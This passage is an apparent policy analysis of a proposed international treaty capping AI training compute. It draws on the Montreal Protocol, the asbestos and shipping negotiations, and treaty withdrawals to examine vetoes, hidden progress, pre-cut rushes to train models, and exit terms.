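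The five-year review cycle would also be far too slow for a compute cap. If training efficiency tripled every year, the largest legal training run just before a review would achieve what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start of the cycle.

### How the ozone limits tightened

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1998. In 1990 the parties decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

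They did so through a procedure called adjustment. A state proposes a faster timetable for a chemical that the treaty already covers, and the other parties receive the proposal at least six months before they meet. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change normally binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after official notification, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice the parties have decided by consensus, but a state that wants to hold out knows that the others could outvote it.

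| Adjustment | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Phase-out of the main CFCs and of halons, used in fire extinguishers, by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC phase-out moved to 1996 and halons to 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010; a lower limit on HCFCs, which are milder substitutes for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out moved to 2005, with 2015 for developing countries |
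| Beijing, 1999 | Lower limits on what developed countries could still produce to supply developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | Deeper early cuts in HCFCs, and a phase-out ten years sooner in developing countries |
| Quito, 2018 | Narrow exemptions for some remaining uses of HCFCs |

The dates for CFCs, halons and HCFCs allow some exemptions, and those in the first three rows apply to developed countries. The Quito decision loosened the rules slightly, so the procedure can relax limits as well as tighten them. But the earlier changes were almost all cuts, and states have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls.

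Climate negotiators have no such vote. They decide by consensus, so states that want stronger action can also stop a modest step. At the summit in Antalya in November 2026, the Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a pact without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

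MIRI's draft has a technical body, which makes it closer to the ozone treaty than to the Paris Agreement, except that it gives the United States and China vetoes. Neither country seems likely to accept a rule that lets others outvote it on AI, so most of the advantage of majority voting would be lost. The parties could still make cuts automatic, as the ozone treaty does. A cut might take effect six months after the technical body announced it unless the United States or China publicly objected, which would at least spare both governments another ratification fight.

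Even the ozone procedure takes about a year from proposal to binding change. If training efficiency triples each year, a limit that was right when proposed would be three times too high when it took effect. The parties would have to base each new limit on the efficiency they expect by that date.

### More time for poorer countries

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person. China and India both qualified. These countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, so they could keep making and buying refrigerators while companies in richer countries developed and tested the replacements.

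Late entrants might ask for a similar grace period under a compute cap. Ozone damage depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so a small user could wait without doing much harm, but a single sufficiently dangerous AI model might harm everyone. At the illustrative rate, if a country were allowed to train at a fixed 10^24 FLOP for ten years, better methods would make the same run about 59,000 times as valuable by the end. A grace period might work for reporting rules or for closing surplus data centres, but not for the cap on training.

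In 2016 the parties agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Companies had adopted HFCs as substitutes because they do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. An adjustment can't add a new group of chemicals, so the parties needed an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The Kigali Amendment has three main timetables. Most developed countries started cutting HFCs in 2019 and must cut them by 85 per cent by 2036. China and most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and have until 2045 to cut it by 80 per cent. India, the Gulf states and a few others do not have to freeze theirs until 2028 and have until 2047 to cut it by 85 per cent. The parties dealt with a dispute over fairness by letting the late starters finish later. A falling cap on training compute would do roughly the opposite, because it would hold late entrants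 below the amount of compute the leaders had used for their old models.

The Kigali Amendment also shows how a treaty can fall behind technology. If AI developers found a way to gain capability without large training runs, changing the cap would not help, even if the treaty let the parties do it quickly. The parties would need a new rule and would probably have to sign a new agreement.

### Is compute as easy to replace?

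Companies could replace CFCs with other gases or with pump sprays, and most customers hardly noticed. Good replacements were not ready for every use in 1987, but the coming limits gave companies a reason to develop them. Each new replacement made the next cut cheaper. Fossil fuels are much harder to replace because whole economies run on them, although cheap solar and wind power now help.

Supporters of a compute cap can argue that people want medicines and working software rather than computation for its own sake. Specialised models could supply some of these, and data centres could keep running existing general models for customers. If so, a cap might cost the economy less than might be expected from the size of the AI industry.

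This argument is reasonable for many commercial uses, but the most obvious substitute for training compute is a more efficient training method, which produces the same capability that the parties want to prevent, whereas new refrigerants do not destroy ozone as CFCs do. A government that wants stronger AI than a rival also has no substitute for it. Compute therefore meets this condition only partly, and less well after each cut, because a cap that falls as training becomes more efficient keeps removing the gains that companies would otherwise use to replace lost compute.

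### A few producers, and a ban on trade

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. Governments could limit the supply by regulating these companies instead of every refrigerator owner.

Compute looks even easier to control in this respect. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the lithography machines used for the most advanced ones. But AI chips keep working for years after they are sold, and China is building its own industry. Each time the limit falls, more organisations also have enough compute to break it, whereas the CFC market shrank as the limits tightened.

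Even when a treaty covers an industry with few producers, it can miss some of them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, years after production should have stopped, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Scientists could detect the gas in air samples from distant monitoring stations, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere.

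The ozone treaty also banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. As more countries joined, those still outside had fewer customers and suppliers for these chemicals, so they lost more trade by staying out. The Paris Agreement has no such measure, and the United States could leave it without losing any trade rights under it.

A similar ban on chips could be very effective against a late entrant with no chip industry, since members could refuse to sell it chips or rent it computing power until it accepted the cap. It would work less well on China, which already faces US export controls. A promise to lift those controls might interest Beijing more than a threat to keep them, but lifting them would also give China more compute for a later breakout. Trained models are much easier to smuggle than gas cylinders, because anyone with a copy can send it over the internet.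 Trade measures are therefore unlikely to produce an agreement between the two leading powers, though they could help extend one to other countries.

### Who would pay, and who would profit?

Richer countries paid much of poorer countries' cost of giving up CFCs through the Multilateral Fund, which has needed only a few billion dollars over three decades. Developing countries need far more to carry out their climate plans, between $455 billion and $584 billion a year according to the draft text for Antalya.

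Compensation might work for compute because a few rich companies own most of the equipment, so governments would know whom to pay. Governments could also offer late entrants access to existing models, which costs much less than a new data centre. But the losses might be far larger than they were for CFCs, and China may want equal standing with the United States more than money.

Some chemical companies could profit from the ozone limits. DuPont resisted regulation for years, then supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It had the money and expertise to develop substitutes, and it could charge more for them. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, so American companies preferred rules that covered their foreign competitors too. Once companies had invested in substitutes, they had a reason to support a faster phase-out.

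Leading AI companies might have a similar interest. If a cap let them keep their older models, nobody could legally train a better competitor, and they would save the cost of building ever larger models. The heads of several companies have already called for slower development. Firms that sell monitoring equipment or specialised models would also gain.

Investors in the leading AI companies have paid for data centres because they expect stronger models. A falling cap would also erode one of these companies' main advantages, because a small company could afford the largest legal training run. The leaders would lose the rest of that advantage if governments required everyone to retire older models. They might support the first cut to keep out challengers and then oppose any rule that affected their existing products. DuPont had new products to sell after CFCs, and AI companies would likewise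 need a business that grows as the cap falls. Safer specialised models might become that business, but it is not yet clear that they would earn as much.

Even with the right commercial incentives, governments would have more to fear from giving up stronger AI than they had from giving up CFCs. In the 1980s, US officials expected the benefits of protecting the ozone layer, mainly fewer skin cancers, to far exceed the cost of giving up CFCs. The United States would probably have gained from cutting its own use even if many other countries had not joined, and changing refrigerants did not weaken it militarily. If a government stopped training stronger AI while its rival continued, it would reduce one source of danger but might also give the rival the lead.

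## Would states stall reviews, hide progress or rush training before a cut?

The United States and China are unlikely to accept majority votes like those in the ozone treaty, so either could block a lower compute cap by refusing to agree to it. A government that expects a cut could also understate its progress in training methods or rush to train models before the limit falls.

### What happens if nobody agrees

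In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body may change the training threshold at once if waiting would pose a security risk. The emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China, the Executive Council's initial members, both approve it. The draft does not say whether the technical body could reissue the same change on day thirty-one.

Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength, because it makes the agreement harder to weaken under short-term pressure. It does make the cap harder to raise, but it also lets one state block a cut, and an unchanged cap gets looser as training methods improve. At the illustrative rate of a threefold cut each year, missing two cuts leaves the cap nine times as high as it would have been. A government that wants stronger models therefore only has to veto the cuts, not persuade others to raise the cap. Catching up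 later would also be hard, because a single ninefold cut would look much more drastic than two threefold ones.

The draft's review conferences would come every three years, which is long enough for 27-fold slack to build up. Scher and colleagues accept that this interval may need to be shorter.

The parties could instead write the cuts into the treaty, so that the cap falls by two-thirds every year unless both governments agree to stop the cuts. The table compares the two rules after a two-year deadlock. It shows the strongest legal training run as a multiple of the strongest allowed on the first day, after adjusting for better methods.

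| Actual gain in efficiency each year | Cap stays the same | Cap falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Threefold | 9 | 1 |
| Fivefold | 25 | 2.8 |

A cap that falls by default works much better if methods improve quickly, but it may be needlessly strict if they don't. With a 1.5-fold gain, the best legal model after two years is only as good as one that a quarter of the original compute would have produced. Both governments might then want to slow the cuts, but either could refuse until it got something in return. China, for example, might demand an end to US chip export controls. Making cuts the default shifts bargaining power from the government that wants a looser cap to the one that minds a strict cap less.

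Diplomats have used a rule of this kind before. Under the UN Security Council's 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal, a party to the deal could report serious non-compliance, and UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a vote any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month despite Russian and Chinese objections. The rule prevented Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make them comply, and both refused to recognise the sanctions.

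### Stalling

The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, requires exporters of listed hazardous chemicals to obtain the importing country's informed consent, but it does not ban the trade. The convention's scientific committee has recommended listing chrysotile (white asbestos), which causes cancer, but a listing needs unanimity. Seven countries, including Canada, Russia and India, objected in 2006. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

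A handful of countries blocked the listing of chrysotile asbestos again in 2017, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*. Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan opposed it in 2023, according to *UN Convention Defiled* by the anti-asbestos campaigner Kazan-Allen. The parties also failed to agree in 2025. They tentatively plan to meet next in Panama City in April 2027, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

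Canada had left the group of objectors by 2023, but other countries were always willing to take its place. The whole chrysotile trade was worth only about $600 million a year in the mid-2000s, so a fairly small industry was enough to delay a modest rule for almost two decades. The parties meet every two years, and if a compute cap depended on meetings like these, each failure to agree would make the cap nine times looser.

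In 2017 supporters of a listing proposed allowing decisions by a 75 per cent vote, as two related treaties on hazardous substances do. The countries defending asbestos vetoed this too, according to Hazards, a campaigning magazine on workplace safety. Another attempt at reform failed in 2023. States with a veto can block its removal, so the parties to a falling cap would have to agree on how decisions will be made before they sign.

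Delay also weakened a proposal in the talks on shipping emissions. In April 2025, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework. It would have limited the emissions intensity of ships' fuel, with limits that tightened between 2028 and 2035, and made ships that exceeded them pay. Members still had to adopt the framework formally in October. The United States threatened trade and port restrictions against countries that supported it, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

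Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, reported that neither supporters nor opponents of adoption had a winning majority at the October session. Singapore moved to postpone the decision, and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on the motion. Delegates voted 57 to 49 to wait a year, according to the lawyers Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell. The vote delayed adoption without opponents having to defeat the framework itself.

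The framework was still largely intact after talks in September 2026, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). But the IMO then gave the day reserved for the vote to its regular committee (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*, 2026). On 4 December that committee ended its meeting with only an outline for a new text. The rules would now take effect in 2029 instead of 2027 (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). Negotiators are also considering slower cuts in the first years and steeper ones later, which would leave more of the effort to future governments.

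Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes other concessions in the new text, which reopens the emissions targets and would let companies comply by investing in projects that might earn them a profit. That idea came from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The original framework is formally still under consideration, but Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, thinks it is increasingly unlikely to be adopted in that form.

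Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's secretary-general, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision that damaged unity could complicate later work on writing guidelines and putting the rules into practice. This argument is even stronger for AI, because nobody could carry out a cut in a country whose government rejected it. But waiting also does more harm in AI, because a two-year delay like the one in shipping would make a compute cap nine times too loose.

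Once IMO members adopt an amendment of this kind, it normally takes effect unless enough countries object. That default did not help the framework, which members never adopted. A compute treaty would therefore have to include its default from the start. Carbon Brief lists China among the framework's supporters and the United States as a leader of its opponents. Stopping the framework took 57 votes at the IMO, but on a council of just those two countries, their disagreement would have been enough.

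### Hiding progress

If the size of each cut depends on how fast methods have improved, a government can get a looser cap by making its progress look slow. Economists know this problem from planned economies. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, observes that planners almost everywhere base future targets partly on current performance. A factory manager must then weigh the reward for a good year against the harder targets that follow. Suppose extra output earns a bonus worth 5 this year but raises next year's target, leaving the manager worse off by 8 that year. If the manager gives next year a weight of 0.9, that loss counts as 7.2 today, which is more than the bonus, so the manager does better by holding back.

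*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) models a planner who does not know how productive a factory is and cannot commit to next year's scheme. In the one-year version, a less productive factory earns no surplus, while a highly productive one earns more if the planner thinks it is probably less productive. A highly productive factory therefore has a reason to hide how productive it is. To persuade it to reveal what it can do, the planner may have to pay more for output in the first year than would otherwise be sensible.

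Under a falling cap, the treaty's technical body would be like the planner and each state like the factory. Suppose efficiency triples every year but states report only a doubling. After a year, the parties lower the cap from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP, but the best legal model is equivalent to one that would have taken 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After three years of such reports, that figure rises to 3.4 × 10^24. A state may also want to hide a better method so that its rival can't copy it.

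MIRI's draft would make it harder to hide progress. The technical body could test models trained with approval and compare their abilities with the compute they used. Inspectors would see the code and the data, and any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. But a state could try better methods in smaller runs, which it would not have to report. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The official tests would then show little progress even though the state's researchers had found better methods. The state could not legally use those methods in a larger run, though, so hiding them would mostly help a state that meant to break or leave the agreement.

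The parties could remove the reason to hide progress by fixing the cuts in advance, at the risk of making them too large or too small. Or they could follow Freixas and colleagues and reward disclosure, for instance with access to chips. The reward would have to be worth more to a government than keeping its method hidden, and a government that believed the method could give it a lead over its rival might refuse any reward.

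Competition is another possible remedy. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in an experiment with firms and workers. The effects nearly disappeared with competition in the labour market, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. The technical body could create some competition by basing each cut on the most efficient training run in any country. If American developers hid a threefold efficiency gain but Chinese developers reported one, the cap would still fall to a third of its level. This works less well if only a few companies can make such gains, or if both governments want a looser cap and keep quiet.

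It is not clear how strong the ratchet effect is outside theory and experiments. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier research can detect the effect where none exists. Unlike factory managers, governments might also want deeper cuts themselves. A leader who feared superintelligence would have good reason to report a dangerous gain, as long as the rival faced the same cut.

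### Rushing before a cut

In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a perverse effect of climate policy, which he called the green paradox. Suppose an oil company can earn $60 from a barrel today or $63 next year. At 5 per cent interest, it has no preference. If it expects stricter climate policy to reduce next year's profit to $50, it will pump the oil now. A policy that tightens gradually can therefore raise emissions in the years before it becomes strict.

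Developers can bring training forward before a cut, even though they cannot store unused computing time as an oil company can leave oil in the ground. A model trained just before the cut stays useful for years. The rush may also do more lasting harm than a rush to extract oil, because the oil might have been burnt later anyway, while the cut would have prevented the model from existing.

Companies have already rushed to buy chips before a limit. In 2023 Chinese internet companies ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips because they expected the US to tighten export controls, which it did that October. The evidence from shipping is more mixed. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warns that shipowners order more vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades with each year of delay. But Dominguez noted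 that many new orders were for ships that can run on two kinds of fuel, so some owners were evidently preparing for rules that had not been adopted.

Yearly cuts would encourage developers to delay training until just before each cut. Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP all year and then falls to a third of that, while training methods become three times as efficient over the year. On the final day, a legal run could achieve what would have taken three times the compute when the year began. A state with 260,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed could train more than 150 models at the cap in the final week. The next day, the strongest new model it could legally train would be only as strong as one trained at the start of the year, and developers would start waiting for the next deadline.

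Smaller, more frequent cuts would leave states less to gain from delaying a cut or rushing training before it. To match a threefold gain in a year, the parties could lower the cap by about 24 per cent every quarter or 9 per cent every month. Just before a monthly cut, the cap would be only about 10 per cent too loose. Governments could hardly negotiate twelve cuts a year, so they would need either a fixed schedule or a formula based on reported progress, and the formula would give states a reason to hide progress.

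MIRI's emergency procedure allows a cut without warning, which would leave developers no time to rush training. But if they expected the United States or China to veto the change, they would only have to wait thirty days. A sudden cut would also be hard on a company halfway through a training run that inspectors had approved.

The parties could also make rushed models less valuable, for example by requiring developers to retire any model that was trained in the three months before a cut and exceeds the new limit. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that nobody had kept a copy, though. For models that predate the agreement, MIRI's draft limits only further training, so a company could gain a good deal by finishing a large model the day before the treaty took effect.

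The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models would have to fall along with the main cap. After three threefold cuts to that cap, developers could use no more than 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train a new model. If the parties forgot to lower the limit on further training, a developer could legally use almost three times as much compute to improve an old model as to train a new one.

### Preparing for the next negotiation

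If the parties negotiate each cut separately, they can also act between meetings to improve their position at the next one. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that set their own policies first and negotiate limits on pollution later. Each region has a reason to adopt policies that would make the other worse off if the talks failed, because the other will then concede more. Beccherle and Tirole call this brinkmanship.

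Upcoming talks can give states a reason to build data centres they would otherwise have no reason to build. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 in total to states A and B, and each would get 3 without one. If they split the remaining 4 equally, each ends up with 5. Before the talks, A could spend 1 on data centres that, if the talks failed, would make A better off by 1 and B worse off by 3. Without a deal, A would then get 4 and B nothing. Splitting the remaining 6 equally would give A 7 and B 3, and A would keep 6 after paying for the data centres. B has the same reason to build. If both do, each still gets 5 from the agreement but keeps only 4. Without talks ahead, neither would profit from building, since each would spend 1 to gain 1.

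Beccherle and Tirole find two other effects. A region invests less in reducing pollution because it might need to pollute more if the talks fail. And if each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, a region that commits itself to polluting more can push others to pollute less. With AI, this last effect could easily be reversed, because a state that saw its rival taking more risks might race harder. In the climate model, all three effects raise pollution even after the regions reach an agreement, and a delayed negotiation can be worse than no negotiation.

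When an ambitious climate treaty is out of reach, Beccherle and Tirole suggest that countries should at least limit the pollution permits they issue now for future use. The equivalent for compute might be a freeze on new data centres while the parties discuss the next cut. That would stop both sides from building data centres to gain leverage in the talks, but it would also preserve A's lead over B, and A could prolong the talks to keep it.

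Preparing well for a cut can also weaken a country's bargaining position. In climate talks, a country that has already invested in renewable energy can reduce emissions cheaply, so the others expect it to accept a smaller allowance. Harstad (2024) explains in *On International Cooperation* that countries foresee this and invest less. If investment falls far enough, a short-term agreement can leave everyone worse off than no agreement. Likewise, if a state had built its AI industry around specialised models, others might expect it to accept a deeper cut in its total chips, or less compensation. The problem is smaller if every state faces the same limit on training runs, because there are no separate allowances to bargain over.

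Harstad recommends long commitments, which give countries time to benefit from their investments. In a University of Oslo article, he suggests commitments that never expire but that the parties renegotiate often, as in trade agreements. A country that had invested in clean technology could then meet its obligations even if the talks failed, so it would bargain from a stronger position. For compute, this would mean a long schedule of cuts that stays in force until the parties agree on a new one.

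Nobody knows what the right limits will be decades from now, a difficulty Harstad acknowledges for climate. In AI, a single breakthrough could make a schedule far too loose within a year. The parties could choose very steep cuts to be safe and expect to soften them later. But a government whose rival refused to soften them would have to accept a cap it considered needlessly strict or leave the agreement.

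## When would a state leave rather than accept the next cut?

A government that finds the next cut too strict may be able to leave the agreement lawfully instead of breaking it, because most treaties allow withdrawal. A compute agreement would probably have a withdrawal clause too, and its terms would influence whether states sign and how long they stay.

### What a withdrawal clause does

Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) distinguishes leaving a treaty from breaking it. A state that leaves announces its decision, needs nobody's consent and has no further obligations once it has followed the procedure. A state that breaks a treaty often tries to hide it, and the other parties may retaliate by suspending their own obligations or imposing any sanctions the treaty provides. They can still punish a state that leaves lawfully, but only by means outside the treaty.

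Helfer counts 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with about 32,000 ratifications. Many were routine, as when a government replaced an old labour convention with a newer one.

Most withdrawal clauses require a state to give notice but not a reason. Arms control treaties usually require that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the state's supreme interests, but the state judges for itself whether they have. If a treaty allows exit without setting a notice period, the default notice period in international law is twelve months. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that more than half of the treaties in political scientist Barbara Koremenos's sample depart from this default.

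Governments include withdrawal clauses because they do not know how a treaty will turn out. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states may refuse to commit themselves if they expect circumstances to change what they gain. A limited duration insures them against such changes, and in a random sample of agreements, states used limited durations more often when they faced more uncertainty. A right to leave gives similar insurance. Suppose a government thinks a compute agreement has a 60 per cent chance of bringing it a gain of 5 and a 40 per cent chance of bringing it a loss of 10. If it can never leave, the agreement is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so it refuses to sign. If it can leave a bad agreement and lose only 2, signing is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2.

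But its rival can also leave, which makes the rival's promise less valuable. Helfer points out that states invest less in complying if they fear that their partners will leave. Governments that are not serious about complying are also less likely to join if the exit terms are strict. The size of these effects is less clear. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that little was known about how exit clauses affect decisions to join environmental treaties.

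Omitting a withdrawal clause does not stop states from leaving. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither organisation's charter provided for withdrawal. All of them returned within a few years, but a state that left a compute cap for that long might have time to build superintelligence.

### Working out when to leave

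A state has reason to stay as long as

V − C > W − F

A state will accept the next cut if V − C is greater than W − F. V is what the state gains from the other parties' restraint, C is what it loses by making the cut, W is what it expects to gain outside the agreement, and F is the penalty for leaving. If V is 10, W is 6 and F is 2, leaving is worth 4, so the state will accept any cut for which C is less than 6.

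Suppose the treaty schedules three yearly cuts that will cause this state losses of 3, 5 and 7. The state accepts the first two and wants to leave before the third. If the treaty requires twelve months' notice, the state has to give notice by the day of the second cut. Its rival can read the same schedule, estimate the same losses and expect the notice on that day. If the treaty required two years' notice, the state would have to decide by the day of the first cut, when it would know much less about how much it would lose from the third.

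A government may also give notice without intending to leave. Helfer describes the notice period as a time when a state can threaten to leave, win concessions and then stay. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which limited airlines' liability for accidents, and withdrew the notice after getting the changes it wanted. Under a cap with yearly cuts, a state could give notice on the day of each cut and spend the following year demanding that the next one be smaller. The other parties would not know whether the threat was serious and might start preparing to race. The parties could prevent such bluffs by making notice irrevocable, but then a government that gave notice in a crisis could not easily change its mind.

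The value of leaving also depends on what other states do afterwards. A country that leaves a climate treaty still benefits from other countries' cuts, while one that leaves a trade agreement loses access to the other members' markets. If the United States left a compute agreement, China would very likely resume training, so W would be the value of a race and might be low. A smaller state could hope that the two leading powers would keep restraining each other after it left. If they did, it would keep most of V and gain the freedom to train, so the agreement would need a larger penalty to keep that state in.

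Part of the penalty for leaving is damage to relations with the other members. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. This might worry a government that depends on trade deals, but it would hardly deter one that expected a decisive lead in AI.

### Why states have left treaties

If states leave agreements because of scheduled obligations, we would expect them to leave shortly before a demanding one falls due. Some well-known cases suggest this happens, but not very often.

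| State and treaty | Notice given | Main trigger | Was a new burden due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1993, revived in 2003 | Its nuclear programme | An inspection, in 1993 |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 2001 | Plans for missile defence | No |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol | 2011 | A target it was going to miss | Yes |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 2019 | A Russian missile | No |
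| United States, Paris Agreement | 2019 and 2025 | A new president | No |
| Five European states, landmine ban | 2025 | The threat from Russia | No |

Canada fits the prediction best. It had promised to keep its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 at 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they were well above that level when it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that complying would mean sending about C$14 billion to other countries, mainly for emission credits. A party that missed its target also had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every tonne of excess. Canada's withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the end of 2012, so it never had to buy the credits or make up the excess. The Conservative government had disliked the target since it took office in 2006 and complained that neither the United States nor China had a binding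 one. The deadline therefore explains the timing of Canada's withdrawal better than the government's desire to leave.

The American exits from the Paris Agreement had little to do with any coming obligation, since President Trump could have weakened the American climate pledge and stayed. The withdrawal clause slowed the first exit. Trump announced it in June 2017, but the agreement did not allow notice until three years after it took effect, and then required another year's wait. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, and Joe Biden brought it back 107 days later. The second exit took only a year, until January 2026, because the three-year bar had expired. A long notice period can last beyond the term of the government that gives notice, but only if voters replace that government in time.

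The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. Its limit had stayed the same, but by 2001 the United States wanted to build such defences against smaller hostile states. President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered this, and the United States left after six months' notice. An unchanged compute cap could likewise become harder for a government to accept if it came to see AI as essential to its defence.

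The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which they finished doing in 1991. The United States left in 2019, saying that Russia had deployed a banned missile. American officials also pointed to China, which was outside the treaty and had many such missiles. V had fallen for the United States because Russia no longer showed restraint and China had never promised any.

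Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also had no cuts left to avoid when they gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the landmine ban, because they had destroyed their stockpiles years before. But Russia had never joined the ban and was using mines in Ukraine, and all five feared that it might attack them next.

North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, soon after the International Atomic Energy Agency had demanded a special inspection to look for undeclared plutonium production. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and declared that its withdrawal took effect at once. Many states do not accept that the withdrawal was valid. A compute agreement could avoid the same dispute by requiring a state that suspends its notice to serve a full new notice period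 if it later decides to leave.

Canada is thus the only clear example of a state leaving to escape a scheduled burden. Japan gave notice in 1934 while its permitted share of heavy cruisers was falling, but it had other reasons as well. The rarity of such exits offers limited reassurance, because most of these treaties scheduled no further burdens. START I and the Montreal Protocol are better comparisons, since their limits did fall. Either side could have left START I at six months' notice, but neither did, and no state has left the Montreal Protocol. However, those cuts were fairly cheap for the states that had to make them, whereas Canada's target was expensive.

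The states that left the ABM, INF and landmine treaties each feared a country that the treaty did not bind, which suggests another danger. If an outsider's AI programme lowered V from 10 to 8 in the earlier example, the state would accept a cut only if it lost less than 4 from it. It would then leave before the second cut instead of the third, even though the schedule had not changed.

### How a state would leave under MIRI's draft

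MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. Its withdrawal article uses the "extraordinary events" wording and requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those months, the departing state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and its advanced chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go further than any they could readily find in earlier treaties.

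The chips matter more than the length of the notice. The table below gives MIRI's estimates of how long clusters would take to complete a run at the main cap, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. The last column extends those estimates to a run of 10^27 FLOP.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
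| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 4 months |

A state that still had 10,000 H100-equivalents when its notice expired could therefore exceed the cap by the end of the following day. After three threefold cuts to the cap, it would need only about an hour. Its rival would have twelve months' warning to prepare, and could give notice a day later and be free of the cap a day later. That would prevent a long head start, but not the race that MIRI wants to stop.

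The order in which a departing state gives up its chips also matters, because it could use those it still has for a large training run. Suppose a state with a million H100-equivalents gives up the same number every month for a year. After three months it still has 750,000, enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 15 days. Such a run would break the agreement, but a government that has already decided to leave may not care much. Even after eleven months it has about 83,000, enough for 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. The parties could require the state to switch off every large cluster on the day it gives notice and remove the chips afterwards. Data centres that run AI services for hospitals or banks would then shut down before the state had left, so no government could give notice just as a bargaining tactic.

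The draft also includes measures meant to keep states from preparing a quick breakout. The Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Every transfer of AI chip-making equipment also needs its approval, because a country could otherwise join, acquire a supply chain and then leave.

A state that leaves is still exposed to what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence, the remaining parties may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks, chip seizures or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres.

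### Are these terms enforceable?

Penalties for leaving might work against a small country without its own chip industry, because the others could stop selling it chips and its existing ones would wear out. But MIRI's examples are not very encouraging. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, and admit that sanctions did not stop the country's nuclear programme. Their other precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

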